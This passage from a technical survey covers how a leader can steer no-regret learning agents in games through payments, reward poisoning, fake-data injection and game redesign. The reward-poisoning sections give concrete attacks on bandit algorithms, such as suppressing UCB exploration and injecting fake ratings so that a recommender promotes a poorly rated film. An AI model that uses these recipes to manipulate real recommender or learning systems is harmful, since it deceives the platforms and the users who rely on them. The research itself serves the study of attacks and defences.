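where $x_i$ is the follower's strategy, $d_i$ is its target strategy, and $x_{-i}$ and $d_{-i}$ are the same for the others.

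The bonus grows with the overlap between the follower's strategy and its target. In the stag hunt, it gives the target action an advantage of α. The compensation is what the follower's strategy would have earned if the others had played their targets, minus what it earned against their actual play. This difference is negative when the follower benefits from others deviating from their targets, but the leader cannot charge anyone. The leader therefore subtracts the smallest possible value of the difference, which raises the payment by the same amount for every strategy. This keeps the payment from falling below zero without changing the follower's preferences.

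The table below shows this calculation for follower 1 when both other followers have deviated. It omits a constant part of the bonus that does not affect follower 1's choice.

| Target | Others play | Follower 1 plays | Payoff in the game | Bonus | Compensation | Added by correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on Stag | Hare | Stag | 0 | α | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 + α |
| All on Stag | Hare | Hare | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
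| All on Hare | Stag | Stag | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All on Hare | Stag | Hare | 0.125 | α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 + α |

In both cases the follower does better with the target action, although the others' behaviour favours the alternative. After the payment, a follower earns what it would have earned if everyone else had played the target, plus the bonus and an amount it cannot influence. Since the target is an equilibrium, a follower gains nothing by deviating when everyone else plays the target, and each deviation adds to its regret in proportion to α.

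No single payment exceeds 3, where payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1. For n followers with regret R(T) and a game with |Z| possible endings, Zhang and colleagues set α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T. Once α is at most 1/|Z|, the directness gap and the average payment are both at most 3|Z|√ε. If regret grows like √T, both bounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as when followers choose simultaneously, but the constants are much larger. The stag hunt has 18 possible endings, and with a regret of √T its bound falls below 0.1 only after about 12 trillion rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten these constants.

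### Why a fixed cap fails when the leader sees only the path

The compensation depends on what the other players would have done at points in the game that play may not have reached. With trajectory feedback, the leader can only set a payment for each possible ending, which limits how it can move followers out of the wrong equilibrium.

Suppose that all three followers choose Hare and the leader wants follower 1 to switch to Stag. Only two endings are useful for this.

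- **Follower 1 hunts alone and chooses Stag.** A payment of more than 0.5 here would be enough, but the same ending occurs in a quarter of the rounds when everyone is on target. The leader would have to go on paying more than 0.125 per round on average.
- **Follower 1 moves first in the group and chooses Stag, and the next hunter chooses Hare.** This never happens when everyone is on target, so a reward for it costs nothing in the long run. While the others choose Hare, however, follower 1 is in this position in only one round out of twelve. Giving up Hare costs it 0.125 per round on average, so the reward has to exceed 12 × 0.125 = 1.5.

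With n followers instead of three, this second ending has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and a follower who gives up Hare loses 1/(2(n + 1)) per round. The reward must therefore exceed n/2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no constant cap on individual payments is enough for all games. For any cap P, they take a stag hunt with at least 4P followers. They assume that the followers all play Hare whenever that is an equilibrium of the round's game, payments included, and otherwise play some other equilibrium, so no follower has any regret.

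If some follower chooses Stag less than half of the time, the followers' combined payoff stays well below its maximum. If all of them choose Stag at least half of the time, everyone choosing Hare cannot have been an equilibrium, so the leader must have offered at least one follower enough to switch to Stag. Because of the cap, payments at the rarely reached ending can supply at most half of this incentive. The leader has to attach the rest to the choice of Stag itself, and it actually pays this amount repeatedly. In every round, the shortfall in the followers' combined payoff and the expected payments add up to at least 1/(8(n + 1)), so they cannot both go to zero. The published proof gives twice this figure, but its steps support only the smaller one. The conclusion is the same.

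These followers coordinate against the leader, as they do in the proof that no fixed budget is enough, so this result has the same limitation. It also leaves open whether a constant cap would work if the leader could choose one to suit the game.

### Letting the cap grow

Under *TrajectorySteer*, the scheme that Zhang and colleagues propose for trajectory feedback, the leader pays each follower a small bonus α if none of them strayed on the path played. If any follower strayed, the leader pays nothing to those that strayed and a large amount P to every other follower, including those that never had to act.

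In the three-player stag hunt, P = 2 and α = 0.1 make Stag better than Hare by at least 0.067 per round on average, whatever the others do. Stag would remain better even without the bonus, so a constant cap of 2 is enough in this game. The transition is expensive because the leader pays 4 per round while all three followers choose Hare, since somebody strays in every round and the other two collect 2 each. Once everyone chooses Stag, the leader pays a total of 0.3 per round.

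In general the leader cannot make the target the best choice regardless of what others do. A follower's reasons to comply depend on whether the others comply, and theirs depend on it in turn. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by bounding how much the followers' lapses can weaken one another's incentives. Let Δ be the average probability of straying, added up over all followers, and let ε now be R(T)/T. Their proof arrives at

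$$\Big(\alpha-\frac{4|Z|}{P}\Big)\,\Delta\;\le\;2P\varepsilon.$$

The bonus α gives each follower an incentive to comply, and the others' lapses can reduce that incentive by at most 4|Z|/P. The inequality limits Δ only if αP is greater than 4|Z|. But the leader has to shrink α to bring its average payment to zero, so it has to raise P at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues keep the product αP at 8|Z|. Their bonus is $\alpha=4\sqrt{|Z|}\,\sqrt[4]{\varepsilon}$, and the large payment is therefore $P=8|Z|/\alpha$, which grows as the bonus shrinks. The directness gap is then at most 2√ε and the average payment at most 2α. For followers whose regret grows like √T, the guarantees compare as follows:

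| Setting | Largest single payment | Directness gap | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choices | Just over 1 | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Several steps, full feedback | At most 3 | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Several steps, trajectory feedback | Grows like $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ |

When the leader sees only the path, the followers therefore converge no more slowly, but steering is more expensive. With 10,000 times as many rounds, the limit on the average payment falls only to about a third of its earlier value, instead of a tenth. The guarantee also requires α to be at most 1, which takes about 6.9 billion rounds in the three-player stag hunt with a regret of √T. By then the leader must be prepared to pay 144 at once in a game where nobody can earn more than 1.

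Yorulmaz and Başar later analyzed the same payment rule and found that a smaller cap is enough in large games. They require αP to be at least 8n, where n is the number of followers, so the condition no longer depends on the number of possible endings. For the stag hunt, this lowers the minimum αP from 144 to 24.

### Experiments with benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues tested *TrajectorySteer* in four games that researchers use as benchmarks:

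- **Kuhn poker**, a simplified form of poker, here with three players.
- **Sheriff**, in which a smuggler loads up to one illegal item and offers bribes, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect the cargo.
- **Battleship** on 2 × 2 grids with two shots per player. Losing a ship costs a player twice as much as sinking one of the same value earns.
- **Ridesharing**, in which two drivers compete for passengers on a small road network and get nothing if they reach a passenger at the same moment.

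All followers learned with CFR+, a no-regret algorithm for games with several steps. The leader computed the best equilibrium in advance. In Kuhn poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, this was the equilibrium with the highest payoff for player 1. In the other games, it was the one with the highest combined payoff. Many of these equilibria involve randomness and cannot be reached with payments alone, so the leader also sent recommendations.

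The followers played ten rounds without payments before steering began. Zhang and colleagues considered the values of α and P in their theorem too extreme for practical use, so they kept P constant and adjusted α according to how far the followers were from the target at the time. They ran every combination of game and equilibrium type with P multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The leader's objective reached its optimal value in every game and for every type of equilibrium. A larger P brought the followers to equilibrium sooner but cost more. In most cases, a P of no more than 8 brought them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. CFR+ followers are therefore much easier to steer than those in the theorem's worst case, which requires a cap that keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues did not run the benchmark games with bandit learners, whose estimates are noisier. They tried EXP3 followers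 only in the two-player stag hunt.

Their plots show payoffs and payments over time but not the directness gap. Yorulmaz and Başar measured the gap, also with CFR+ followers, and found that followers learn to obey and reach good outcomes at different speeds. In their stag hunt, two followers choose simultaneously and earn 1 each if both choose Stag. The leader recommends actions while it is still working out which outcome to aim for. Over 20 runs, the followers began to obey after the first few updates. After that, the leader no longer owed the large payments and paid only the shrinking bonus.

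The leader's own payoff improved more slowly, because the leader was still searching for the right target and its early recommendations were close to random. In runs plotted up to round 60,000, followers that started from ten different points all moved first toward choosing Stag half of the time, as recommended, and then shifted together toward Stag as the recommendations improved. In two-player Kuhn poker, over ten runs of 50,000 steering rounds, the directness gap, the payments and the leader's shortfall all declined after an unsettled start.

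### Several followers and no payments

A leader that cannot pay has to rely on its own moves. Deng and colleagues proved that this is enough to earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against one no-regret follower with no redundant actions. The result fails with two or more followers because they also react to one another.

With several followers, the Stackelberg value needs a new definition. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the followers play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game among them. If that game has several equilibria, the optimistic value uses the one that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic value uses the one that is worst. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives two games in which the leader earns less than these values. In both, follower 1 chooses Top or Bottom, follower 2 chooses Left or Right, and the leader has only one move.

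| Followers' choices | Payoff to each follower | Leader's payoff, game 1 | Leader's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In game 1 the optimistic value is 1, which the leader earns if the followers settle on Bottom and Right. If they start with Top and Left, each gets 1 and has no regret, so they can stay there forever and the leader earns 0. A leader with money could solve this equilibrium selection problem. Because Bottom and Right is an equilibrium, conditional payments would bring the followers there at an average cost that goes to zero.

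In game 2 every Nash equilibrium gives the leader 0, so even the pessimistic value is 0. But the followers can cycle through (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left), earning 2/3 each per round on average. Neither could have earned more by always playing one action or by replacing every use of one action with the other, so they have no regret and no swap regret. The leader averages −1/3 per round.

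The cycle works because the followers' choices are correlated, although nobody coordinates them. Over time, followers with vanishing swap regret approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no follower, knowing only its own action, would gain by replacing it with another. D'Andrea therefore defines the correlated Stackelberg value as

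$$v_{\text{corr}}=\max_{y}\;\min_{\Phi\in CE(G_y)}U_L(\Phi,y)$$

where y is the leader's mixed strategy, $G_y$ is the game that it creates among the followers, $CE(G_y)$ is the set of that game's correlated equilibria, and $U_L$ is the leader's payoff.

The leader can secure this value, up to an arbitrarily small loss, by drawing its move independently from the best y in every round. The followers then face the same average payoffs in every round, and their record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria of $G_y$. Even the worst of these equilibria gives the leader $v_{\text{corr}}$. In game 2 this value is −1/3, the same as the cycle yields, so the leader cannot guarantee more in that game.

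If the followers have only vanishing external regret, their play can approach a set that can be larger, which D'Andrea names after the statistician James Hannan. The leader is then guaranteed only the worst outcome in that set. The two sets are the same when each follower has two actions, as here, but can differ when followers have more actions.

D'Andrea's two leaders are powerless because they have only one move. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies leaders whose moves affect the followers' payoffs. Follow-the-regularized-leader is a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, and the "leader" in its name is the action with the best record so far. One of the paper's two conditions for controlling several followers requires the leader to have a mixed strategy that makes the followers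 indifferent between their actions, so that their probabilities stop changing. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, playing each move with equal probability does this. If small departures from such a strategy can push the followers' probabilities in every direction, the leader can move the followers from any mixture of actions to any other.

This result requires that the leader know both the game and the learning rule, and that the followers adjust continuously to their expected payoffs. It covers only mixtures that give every action some probability, so the leader can bring the followers close to a single target action but cannot make them reach it in finite time.

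## Changing the rewards that followers observe

Payments for the target action continue after the follower has settled on it, but a leader who makes the alternatives look worse has to act only when the follower chooses one of them. Most of the theory comes from computer security, where researchers call this reward poisoning. They usually add up the sizes of the leader's changes to the rewards as a proxy for effort and the risk of detection.

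### Why lowering the alternatives is cheaper

Suppose the leader controls the rewards that the follower observes, and shows 0.4 whenever the follower plays A and the true reward is 0.6. The follower has no other information, so its learning rule behaves as it would if the true reward were 0.4, and its regret guarantee applies to the altered rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) bases its analysis on this equivalence.

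As with payments, the number N of rounds away from the target is therefore at most R/m, where R is the follower's regret and m is the margin in the altered rewards. If the leader changes the reward by at most c in any of those rounds, its total cost C satisfies

$$C\le cN\le \frac{cR}{m}.$$

When the leader takes 0.2 off the reward for A, the follower observes 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so B leads by 0.1. A follower with a regret of 2,000 over a million rounds then plays A or C at most 20,000 times. The leader changes the reward only when the follower plays A, so the reductions total at most 4,000. To keep the same follower on B in every round with payments, the leader would have to spend at least 98,000. The follower bears the difference, because it gives up 0.1 in every round it plays B.

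| A shown as | Margin | Most rounds away from B | Highest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0, with C also shown as 0 | 0.50 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

A larger margin here improves both reliability and the limit on cost, whereas with payments it eventually costs more than it saves.

Because the leader lowers A by the same amount each time, the average rewards the follower observes stay fixed, and the argument covers UCB1 as well as EXP3. EXP3's proven regret bound is about 4,800, so at a margin of 0.1 the limits rise to 48,000 rounds and a total reduction of 9,600 in A's observed rewards.

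The saving depends on bandit feedback. A multiplicative-weights follower with full feedback sees what A would have earned while playing B, so the leader has to falsify A's reward in every round. For a margin of 0.05, the leader would subtract 0.15 from A's observed reward in each of a million rounds, a total of 150,000, which is as much as it would add in bonuses for B.

Making the change too small also costs the leader more than making a payment too small. If the leader offers only 0.05 for B, the follower stays on A and the leader spends almost nothing. If the leader instead lowers the observed reward for A by only 0.05, A still looks best at 0.55, so the follower keeps playing it and the leader pays nearly 50,000 over a million rounds without any effect.

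When the reward is money that reaches the follower's account, the leader can't just report a smaller number and has to impose a fine. A fine of 0.2 on A has the same effect on the follower's learning, and the leader collects up to 4,000 instead of spending it. But the follower earns about 0.5 per round, compared with 0.6 before the fine and 0.65 under a bonus of 0.15, so fines work only if the follower can't easily leave.

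### The attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB followers

The leader in this example knows each action's average reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed how a leader can steer the follower without that knowledge. Their leader sees the follower's action and the true reward, then decides what reward to show. It knows how noisy the rewards are but has to estimate their averages from the same rounds as the follower. It lowers the rewards shown for the other actions, because raising the target's reward would require total changes proportional to T.

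To allow for errors, the leader uses a confidence radius. After N observations of an action, it takes the true average to lie within

$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\ln\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}$$

of the observed one, where σ measures the noise, K is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action in every round. For three actions, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.33 after one observation and 0.05 after a hundred.

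Against an epsilon-greedy follower, the leader waits until the follower plays an action other than B. The leader then shows a reward low enough to put the follower's average for that action at least $2\beta(N_B)$ below its average for B, where $N_B$ is the number of times the follower has played B. This gap is just enough to keep B ahead, because B's current average may be above its true mean by $\beta(N_B)$ and may later fall below it by the same amount. From then on, the follower plays B whenever it does not explore.

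The leader now incurs a cost only in the random rounds. If the follower explores with probability 3/t in round t, it tries A at random about 14 times in a million rounds and about 20 times in a billion. The leader's cost grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, because the sum of 1/t does. In simulations with two actions whose average rewards differed by 0.1 and an exploration rate of 1/t, Jun and colleagues got the follower to play the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

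For UCB followers, the leader lowers the averages of the alternatives by a further amount $\Delta_0$. The follower returns to A only when A's exploration bonus has grown large enough to make up for this. In the version of UCB that Jun and colleagues study, the bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N_A}$, so

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_A}}\ge\Delta_0\;\Rightarrow\; N_A\le\frac{9\sigma^2\ln t}{\Delta_0^2}.$$

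Their theorem adds 2 to this limit to account for the opening rounds. In the running example, with σ and $\Delta_0$ both at 0.1, the follower plays A and C at most 126 times each in a million rounds. The total cost, including the allowance for noise, is at most about 87 with 95 per cent probability. This is far below 4,000 because the leader exploits a specific rule whose exploration slows down, while the 4,000 covers any follower with a regret of 2,000. In a simulation with two actions and ten million rounds, the follower played the target action in all but two rounds.

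### How exploration sets the cost

Unlike random exploration, which continues whatever the follower has seen, UCB's exploration depends on the follower's record. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that a leader who knows the number of rounds $T$ can exploit this by lowering each alternative's average so far after a single trial that even the largest exploration bonus of the game will not bring the follower back. The necessary drop is about $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$, so the total change to the rewards grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$. Jun and colleagues had already found this rate for a known number of rounds.

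Zuo's method also works if the leader doesn't know when the game will end. After the follower's nth trial of an alternative, the leader keeps that alternative's average reward at least $3\sigma\times1.1^n$ below the target's. This gap grows exponentially with n, while the bonus it must offset grows very slowly. The follower therefore tries each alternative at most 14 times in a million rounds and 16 times in a billion.

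Zuo proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Against an epsilon-greedy follower with exploration proportional to 1/t, every successful attack must change the rewards by a total of at least on the order of the payoff gap times log T. The leader can't prevent the random trials, and each time the follower tries the better action, its true reward raises the average again. If exploration never declines, the total change grows in proportion to T. With ε fixed at 0.1, the follower plays A by chance about 33,000 times in a million rounds. The leader must change the reward by 0.1 or more each time, for a total of at least 3,300.

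The same exploration helps the leader, because lowering A's reward gives the follower no information about B. Suppose a follower has tried only A and C, never explores, and will try B only when its averages for both fall below the starting value it assigned to B. If the leader shows it 0.2 for A, it eventually switches to C, which returns 0.3. The leader must then lower C as well, and if the starting value for B is 0, no reward between 0 and 1 is low enough. Jun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the follower tries every action once at the start. Otherwise, the leader must prompt the first trial another way, such as with a temporary payment. One trial may not be enough either. If B returns 0.1 the first time, a follower that doesn't explore will avoid it until its averages for A and C fall below 0.1, so raising that single reward may require less intervention than lowering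 the others.

### Followers whose learning rule is unknown

A leader who doesn't know the follower's rule can't calculate how far to lower each average. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives such a leader an attack that imitates the simple one for known payoffs. Whenever the follower plays an alternative, the leader lowers the reward by its current estimate of that action's advantage over the target, plus the confidence radii for both actions. The changes are large at first and shrink toward the true advantage. For any follower whose regret grows like log T, the total size of these changes also grows like log T.

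Not knowing the follower's learning rule makes the most difference when that rule is UCB. In Liu and Shroff's simulations, their general attack changed the rewards by more in total against UCB than against epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a plausible value for each action at random and plays the action with the highest value. The total change was also much larger than with the attack that Jun and colleagues had tailored to UCB. A leader who can deliberately suppress UCB's exploration can therefore steer it with a small total change, while one who just corrects each reward by the estimated gap needs a comparatively large one.

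Liu and Shroff also studied a leader who can edit the records only once, before the follower's next update, and who aims only to control the follower's next choice. Finding the smallest changes that achieve this is a standard optimization problem. In 1,000 trials with five actions and 1,000 past rounds, every attack succeeded. The changes stayed below 2 per cent of the original rewards for UCB, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and 10 per cent for epsilon-greedy, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

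All these results assume that each action's true rewards come from a fixed distribution. Ma and Zhou drop this assumption and require the altered rewards to stay between 0 and 1. Their leader needs to know only how fast the follower's regret grows. If the target action's reward is always at least ρ, the leader shows a reward of 0 for every other action. The number of rounds in which the follower chooses another action is then at most its regret divided by ρ, and so is the total change to the observed rewards. In a test against EXP3, the target's reward was 0.5 and the alternative's was 1. The attack raised the target's share from 1.5 to 98.5 per cent of a million rounds, with a total change of 14,500 to the observed rewards.

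If the target already has the lowest possible reward, the leader cannot make other actions look worse than it. The leader then has to show a slightly higher reward for the target in every round, and it shrinks this bonus over time. Against EXP3, deviations and cost both grow like $T^{3/4}$, the same rate as the total when a leader uses conditional payments to steer followers to an equilibrium. In Ma and Zhou's test of this case, the target's reward was 0 and the alternative's was 1. EXP3 played the target in 92.4 per cent of a million rounds, and the cost was 114,000.

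When a follower's regret grows like √T, no steering method that works without knowing the follower's learning rule can guarantee a cost that grows more slowly than √T. Learning rules designed to tolerate corrupted rewards increase this cost.

### Redesigning a game

With several followers, the leader can change the payoffs of the whole game. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) leaves the payoffs of the target outcome unchanged and alters the other payoffs so that each follower's target action is better than the alternatives, whatever the other followers do. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two prisoners can each stay silent or confess, and the leader wants both to stay silent. The table gives one prisoner's loss, so lower numbers are better.

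| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original game: stay silent | 2 | 5 |
| Original game: confess | 1 | 4 |
| Redesigned game: stay silent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Redesigned game: confess | 2.5 | 4 |

In the original game, confessing is always better by 1. After the redesign, staying silent is better by 0.5 if the other prisoner is silent and by 2.5 if he confesses. Each prisoner needs to learn only from his own losses. When both stay silent, the leader leaves their losses unchanged and so incurs no cost.

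In the original game, it is not an equilibrium for both prisoners to stay silent. A leader who could only pay them would have to give each at least about 1 per round to keep him silent, or 20 million for the two over ten million rounds. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, the redesign cost about 0.03 per round, or roughly 300,000 in total, because the leader could also raise the loss of a prisoner who confesses alone from 1 to 2.5. A leader who can penalize deviations can therefore reach non-equilibrium outcomes with an average cost that goes to zero.

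In games about money, Ma and colleagues suggest taxes and subsidies as the means. They tested followers that learn with a variant of EXP3 in four games:

| Game | Target | Share of rounds on target, after 10,000 and 10 million rounds | Cost per round, after 10,000 and 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both stay silent | 85%, 99% | 0.71, 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, three players | Everyone volunteers | 60%, 98% | 0.98, 0.05 |
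| Two farmers on a shared pasture | 10 sheep each instead of 12 | 41%, 98% | 9.4, 0.5 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | One plays Rock, the other Paper | 34%, 88% | 1.7, 0.40 |

Each game's costs are in its own units, so they can't be compared across rows. Rock-Paper-Scissors is the hardest case because the target gives one player the worst possible result. The leader can't make that player's alternatives any worse, so it has to reduce the loss at the target by an amount that shrinks over time. Deviations and cost again grow like $T^{3/4}$ when regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

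A fractional result would look odd in a game with only wins, ties and losses. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried randomly making each result either the best or the worst possible one, with probabilities that kept the intended average. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the followers still played the target in 88 per cent of ten million rounds. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) also limits the leader to a fixed set of payoffs and requires the target to be the only equilibrium. In that paper, the leader's penalty depends on how far the new payoffs differ from the original ones, and a defender who checks for small changes can raise that penalty until the leader does best by leaving the game alone.

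### Fake records and bounded rewards

A leader rarely controls the rewards that followers observe in every round. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, give the example of a restaurant app. A restaurant owner can't overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can submit false ones from fake accounts.

Unbounded changes are just as unrealistic. In the attack on UCB from the running example, the leader's first intervention would require showing a reward of about −1.1 for A instead of the true 0.6. Any system that expects values between 0 and 1 would reject this. Smaller changes can also be noticed, and *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies stealth in reward poisoning.

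Fake records avoid both limits. Suppose the follower has played A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6. Fifty fake records of 0 lower the average to 0.4. A UCB follower also counts them as trials, so its exploration bonus for A shrinks. Zeng, He and colleagues prove that once an action has enough records and a low enough average, UCB doesn't return to it for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of records. The number of fake records can therefore grow more slowly than T. Fake records can also describe actions the follower has never played, so they work even if the follower never tries the target.

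When the target is close to the worst possible reward, this approach changes the rule about promoting the target. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider a leader who can add false records only before the follower starts. Let ρ be the height above the minimum to which the leader lifts the target's average. True and mostly poor results for the target will keep arriving and dilute the false ones, so the number of false records in its favour has to be roughly proportional to ρT. The alternatives need enough bad records to shrink their exploration bonuses below ρ, and for UCB that number is proportional to 1/ρ². The total is

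$$a\rho+\frac{b}{\rho^2},\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad a\rho=\frac{2b}{\rho^2},$$

where a and b do not depend on ρ. The leader should therefore spend two thirds of its false records on promoting the target and one third on running down the alternatives. In the corresponding construction for epsilon-greedy, the second term is proportional to 1/ρ and the split is half and half.

The number of records grows slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. For ten films and a million rounds, the leading term is about 124,000 false ratings. If the target is well above the minimum, as B is in the running example, the number of records grows only like $\log T$. In experiments with real film ratings, the target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669. After the attack, UCB recommended it in every round.

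Steering can also fail when the follower's actions determine which situation it faces next. In a linear Markov decision process, the follower estimates rewards from features that many actions share, so making one action look worse can make the target look worse too. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that in some of these problems, an attacker cannot make a follower that uses a standard no-regret algorithm choose the target in nearly all rounds if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T.

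Most of these attacks also rely on a follower that believes everything it observes. An advertiser, however, might check the clicks that a platform reports against its own sales. Suppose a follower learns A's true reward of 0.6 in half the rounds in which it plays A, and averages all its observations. A then appears to be worth 0.5 instead of 0.4, which is no worse than B. The leader can bring the average back to 0.4 by showing 0.2 in the remaining rounds. But if the follower sees the true reward in at least five sixths of those rounds, even showing 0 in the rest doesn't put B ahead.

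## Steering through the leader's own moves

A leader that cannot pay followers or alter the rewards they observe can still steer them through its own moves. A follower cannot detect this by checking whether its rewards are genuine. The leader can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret follower by playing the same well-chosen mixed strategy in every round. It can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based follower by changing its strategy partway through.

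### A safe plan and its margin

Take again the game in which the leader wants the follower to play Right, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

To reach the Stackelberg value of 3.5, the leader plays Up and Down equally often, which leaves the follower indifferent. A follower that then plays Left in every round has no regret, but the leader gets only 1.5 per round, less than the 2 it would get by always playing Up.

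Deng and colleagues avoid this by adding a margin. Let x be the leader's Stackelberg strategy, b the target action and V the Stackelberg value. The leader also needs a second strategy x′, against which b is better for the follower than every other action by at least some κ > 0. In each round the leader draws its move from the mixture (1 − δ)x + δx′, where δ is small. A short proof shows that this works against any no-regret follower.

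1. Against x, the target is at least tied for best. Against x′, it leads by at least κ. Against the mixture, it therefore leads by at least δκ.
2. As with payments, a follower with regret R can therefore stray in at most R/(δκ) rounds.
3. When the follower plays the target, the leader earns $V-\delta\,(V-U_L(x',b))$ on average, where $U_L$ is the leader's payoff.
4. If straying costs the leader at most D per round, its average earnings are at least

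$$V-\delta\,\big(V-U_L(x',b)\big)-\frac{D\,R}{\delta\kappa\,T}.$$

For a fixed δ, the last term goes to zero as T grows, because R grows more slowly than T. The leader can make the middle term as small as it likes by choosing a small δ.

In the example, x′ means always playing Down, κ is 1 and D is 2. Over a million rounds with a regret of 2,000, the guarantees are:

| δ | Probability of Down | Most rounds on Left | Leader's guaranteed average |
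|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 100,000 | 3.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 40,000 | 3.40 |
| 0.09 | 0.545 | 22,222 | 3.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 10,000 | 3.38 |

The best δ is proportional to √(R/T), so when regret grows like √T, the leader's shortfall from 3.5 shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, the same slow rate as for payments.

The leader must know the follower's payoffs, but it doesn't need to know the learning rule or watch what the follower does. The plan also works against UCB1, because a fixed mix of moves gives each of the follower's actions a fixed average reward.

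A suitable x′ does not always exist. Suppose the leader wants the follower to play Left, which gives the follower the same payoff as Right when the leader plays Down and a lower payoff when the leader plays Up. No mix of leader moves makes Left strictly better, so the follower can play Right forever without regret. Deng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the follower has no weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the follower's other actions does at least as well against every leader move.

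Under that assumption, x′ follows from the minimax theorem. Suppose the leader picks a mix of moves to maximize b's lead, and an opponent picks a mix of the follower's other actions to minimize it. Whatever the opponent picks, some leader move puts b strictly ahead, so this contest has a positive value, κ. The leader's best strategy in it is x′.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

The leader could also try to exploit the follower's memory. In the game above, suppose the leader plays Down for 500 rounds and then Up for 500. A mean-based follower, which almost never plays an action whose total payoff is clearly behind, settles on Right during the first half. Right's total reaches 500 while Left's stays at 0. Once the leader switches to Up, Left gains 1 per round but catches up only in round 1,000. The leader earns 3 per round in the first half and 4 in the second, so its average is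 3.5, which equals the Stackelberg value.

The switch gains nothing because the follower has only two actions. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against such a follower, in a constant-sum game, or against a follower with low swap regret. With three actions and a mean-based follower, it can. They use this game, in which ε is a small positive number:

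| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the follower plays Right, but the follower's best response to Bottom is Mid. Hartline works out what each fixed mix would bring. With ε = 0.1 and p as the probability of Top:

| Probability of Top | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
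| Below 0.5 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.91 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is below 0 |
| Above 0.91 | Left | 0 |

At p = 0.5, Right ties with Mid and also gives the leader 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, and the leader can secure it by always playing Top.

In the better plan, the leader plays Top for the first half of the rounds (the build-up phase) and Bottom for the second half (the switch phase). Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the follower always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far.

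| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Left's total at the end | Mid's total at the end | Right's total at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

During the build-up phase, Mid falls 500 behind Right. After the switch, Mid is the best reply in every round, but the follower judges it by its whole record, and Mid needs all 500 remaining rounds to catch up. Left's small lead runs out after 50 rounds, and the follower then plays Right for 450 rounds, which earns the leader 2 per round. The leader's average is 0.9, or 1 − ε in general, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

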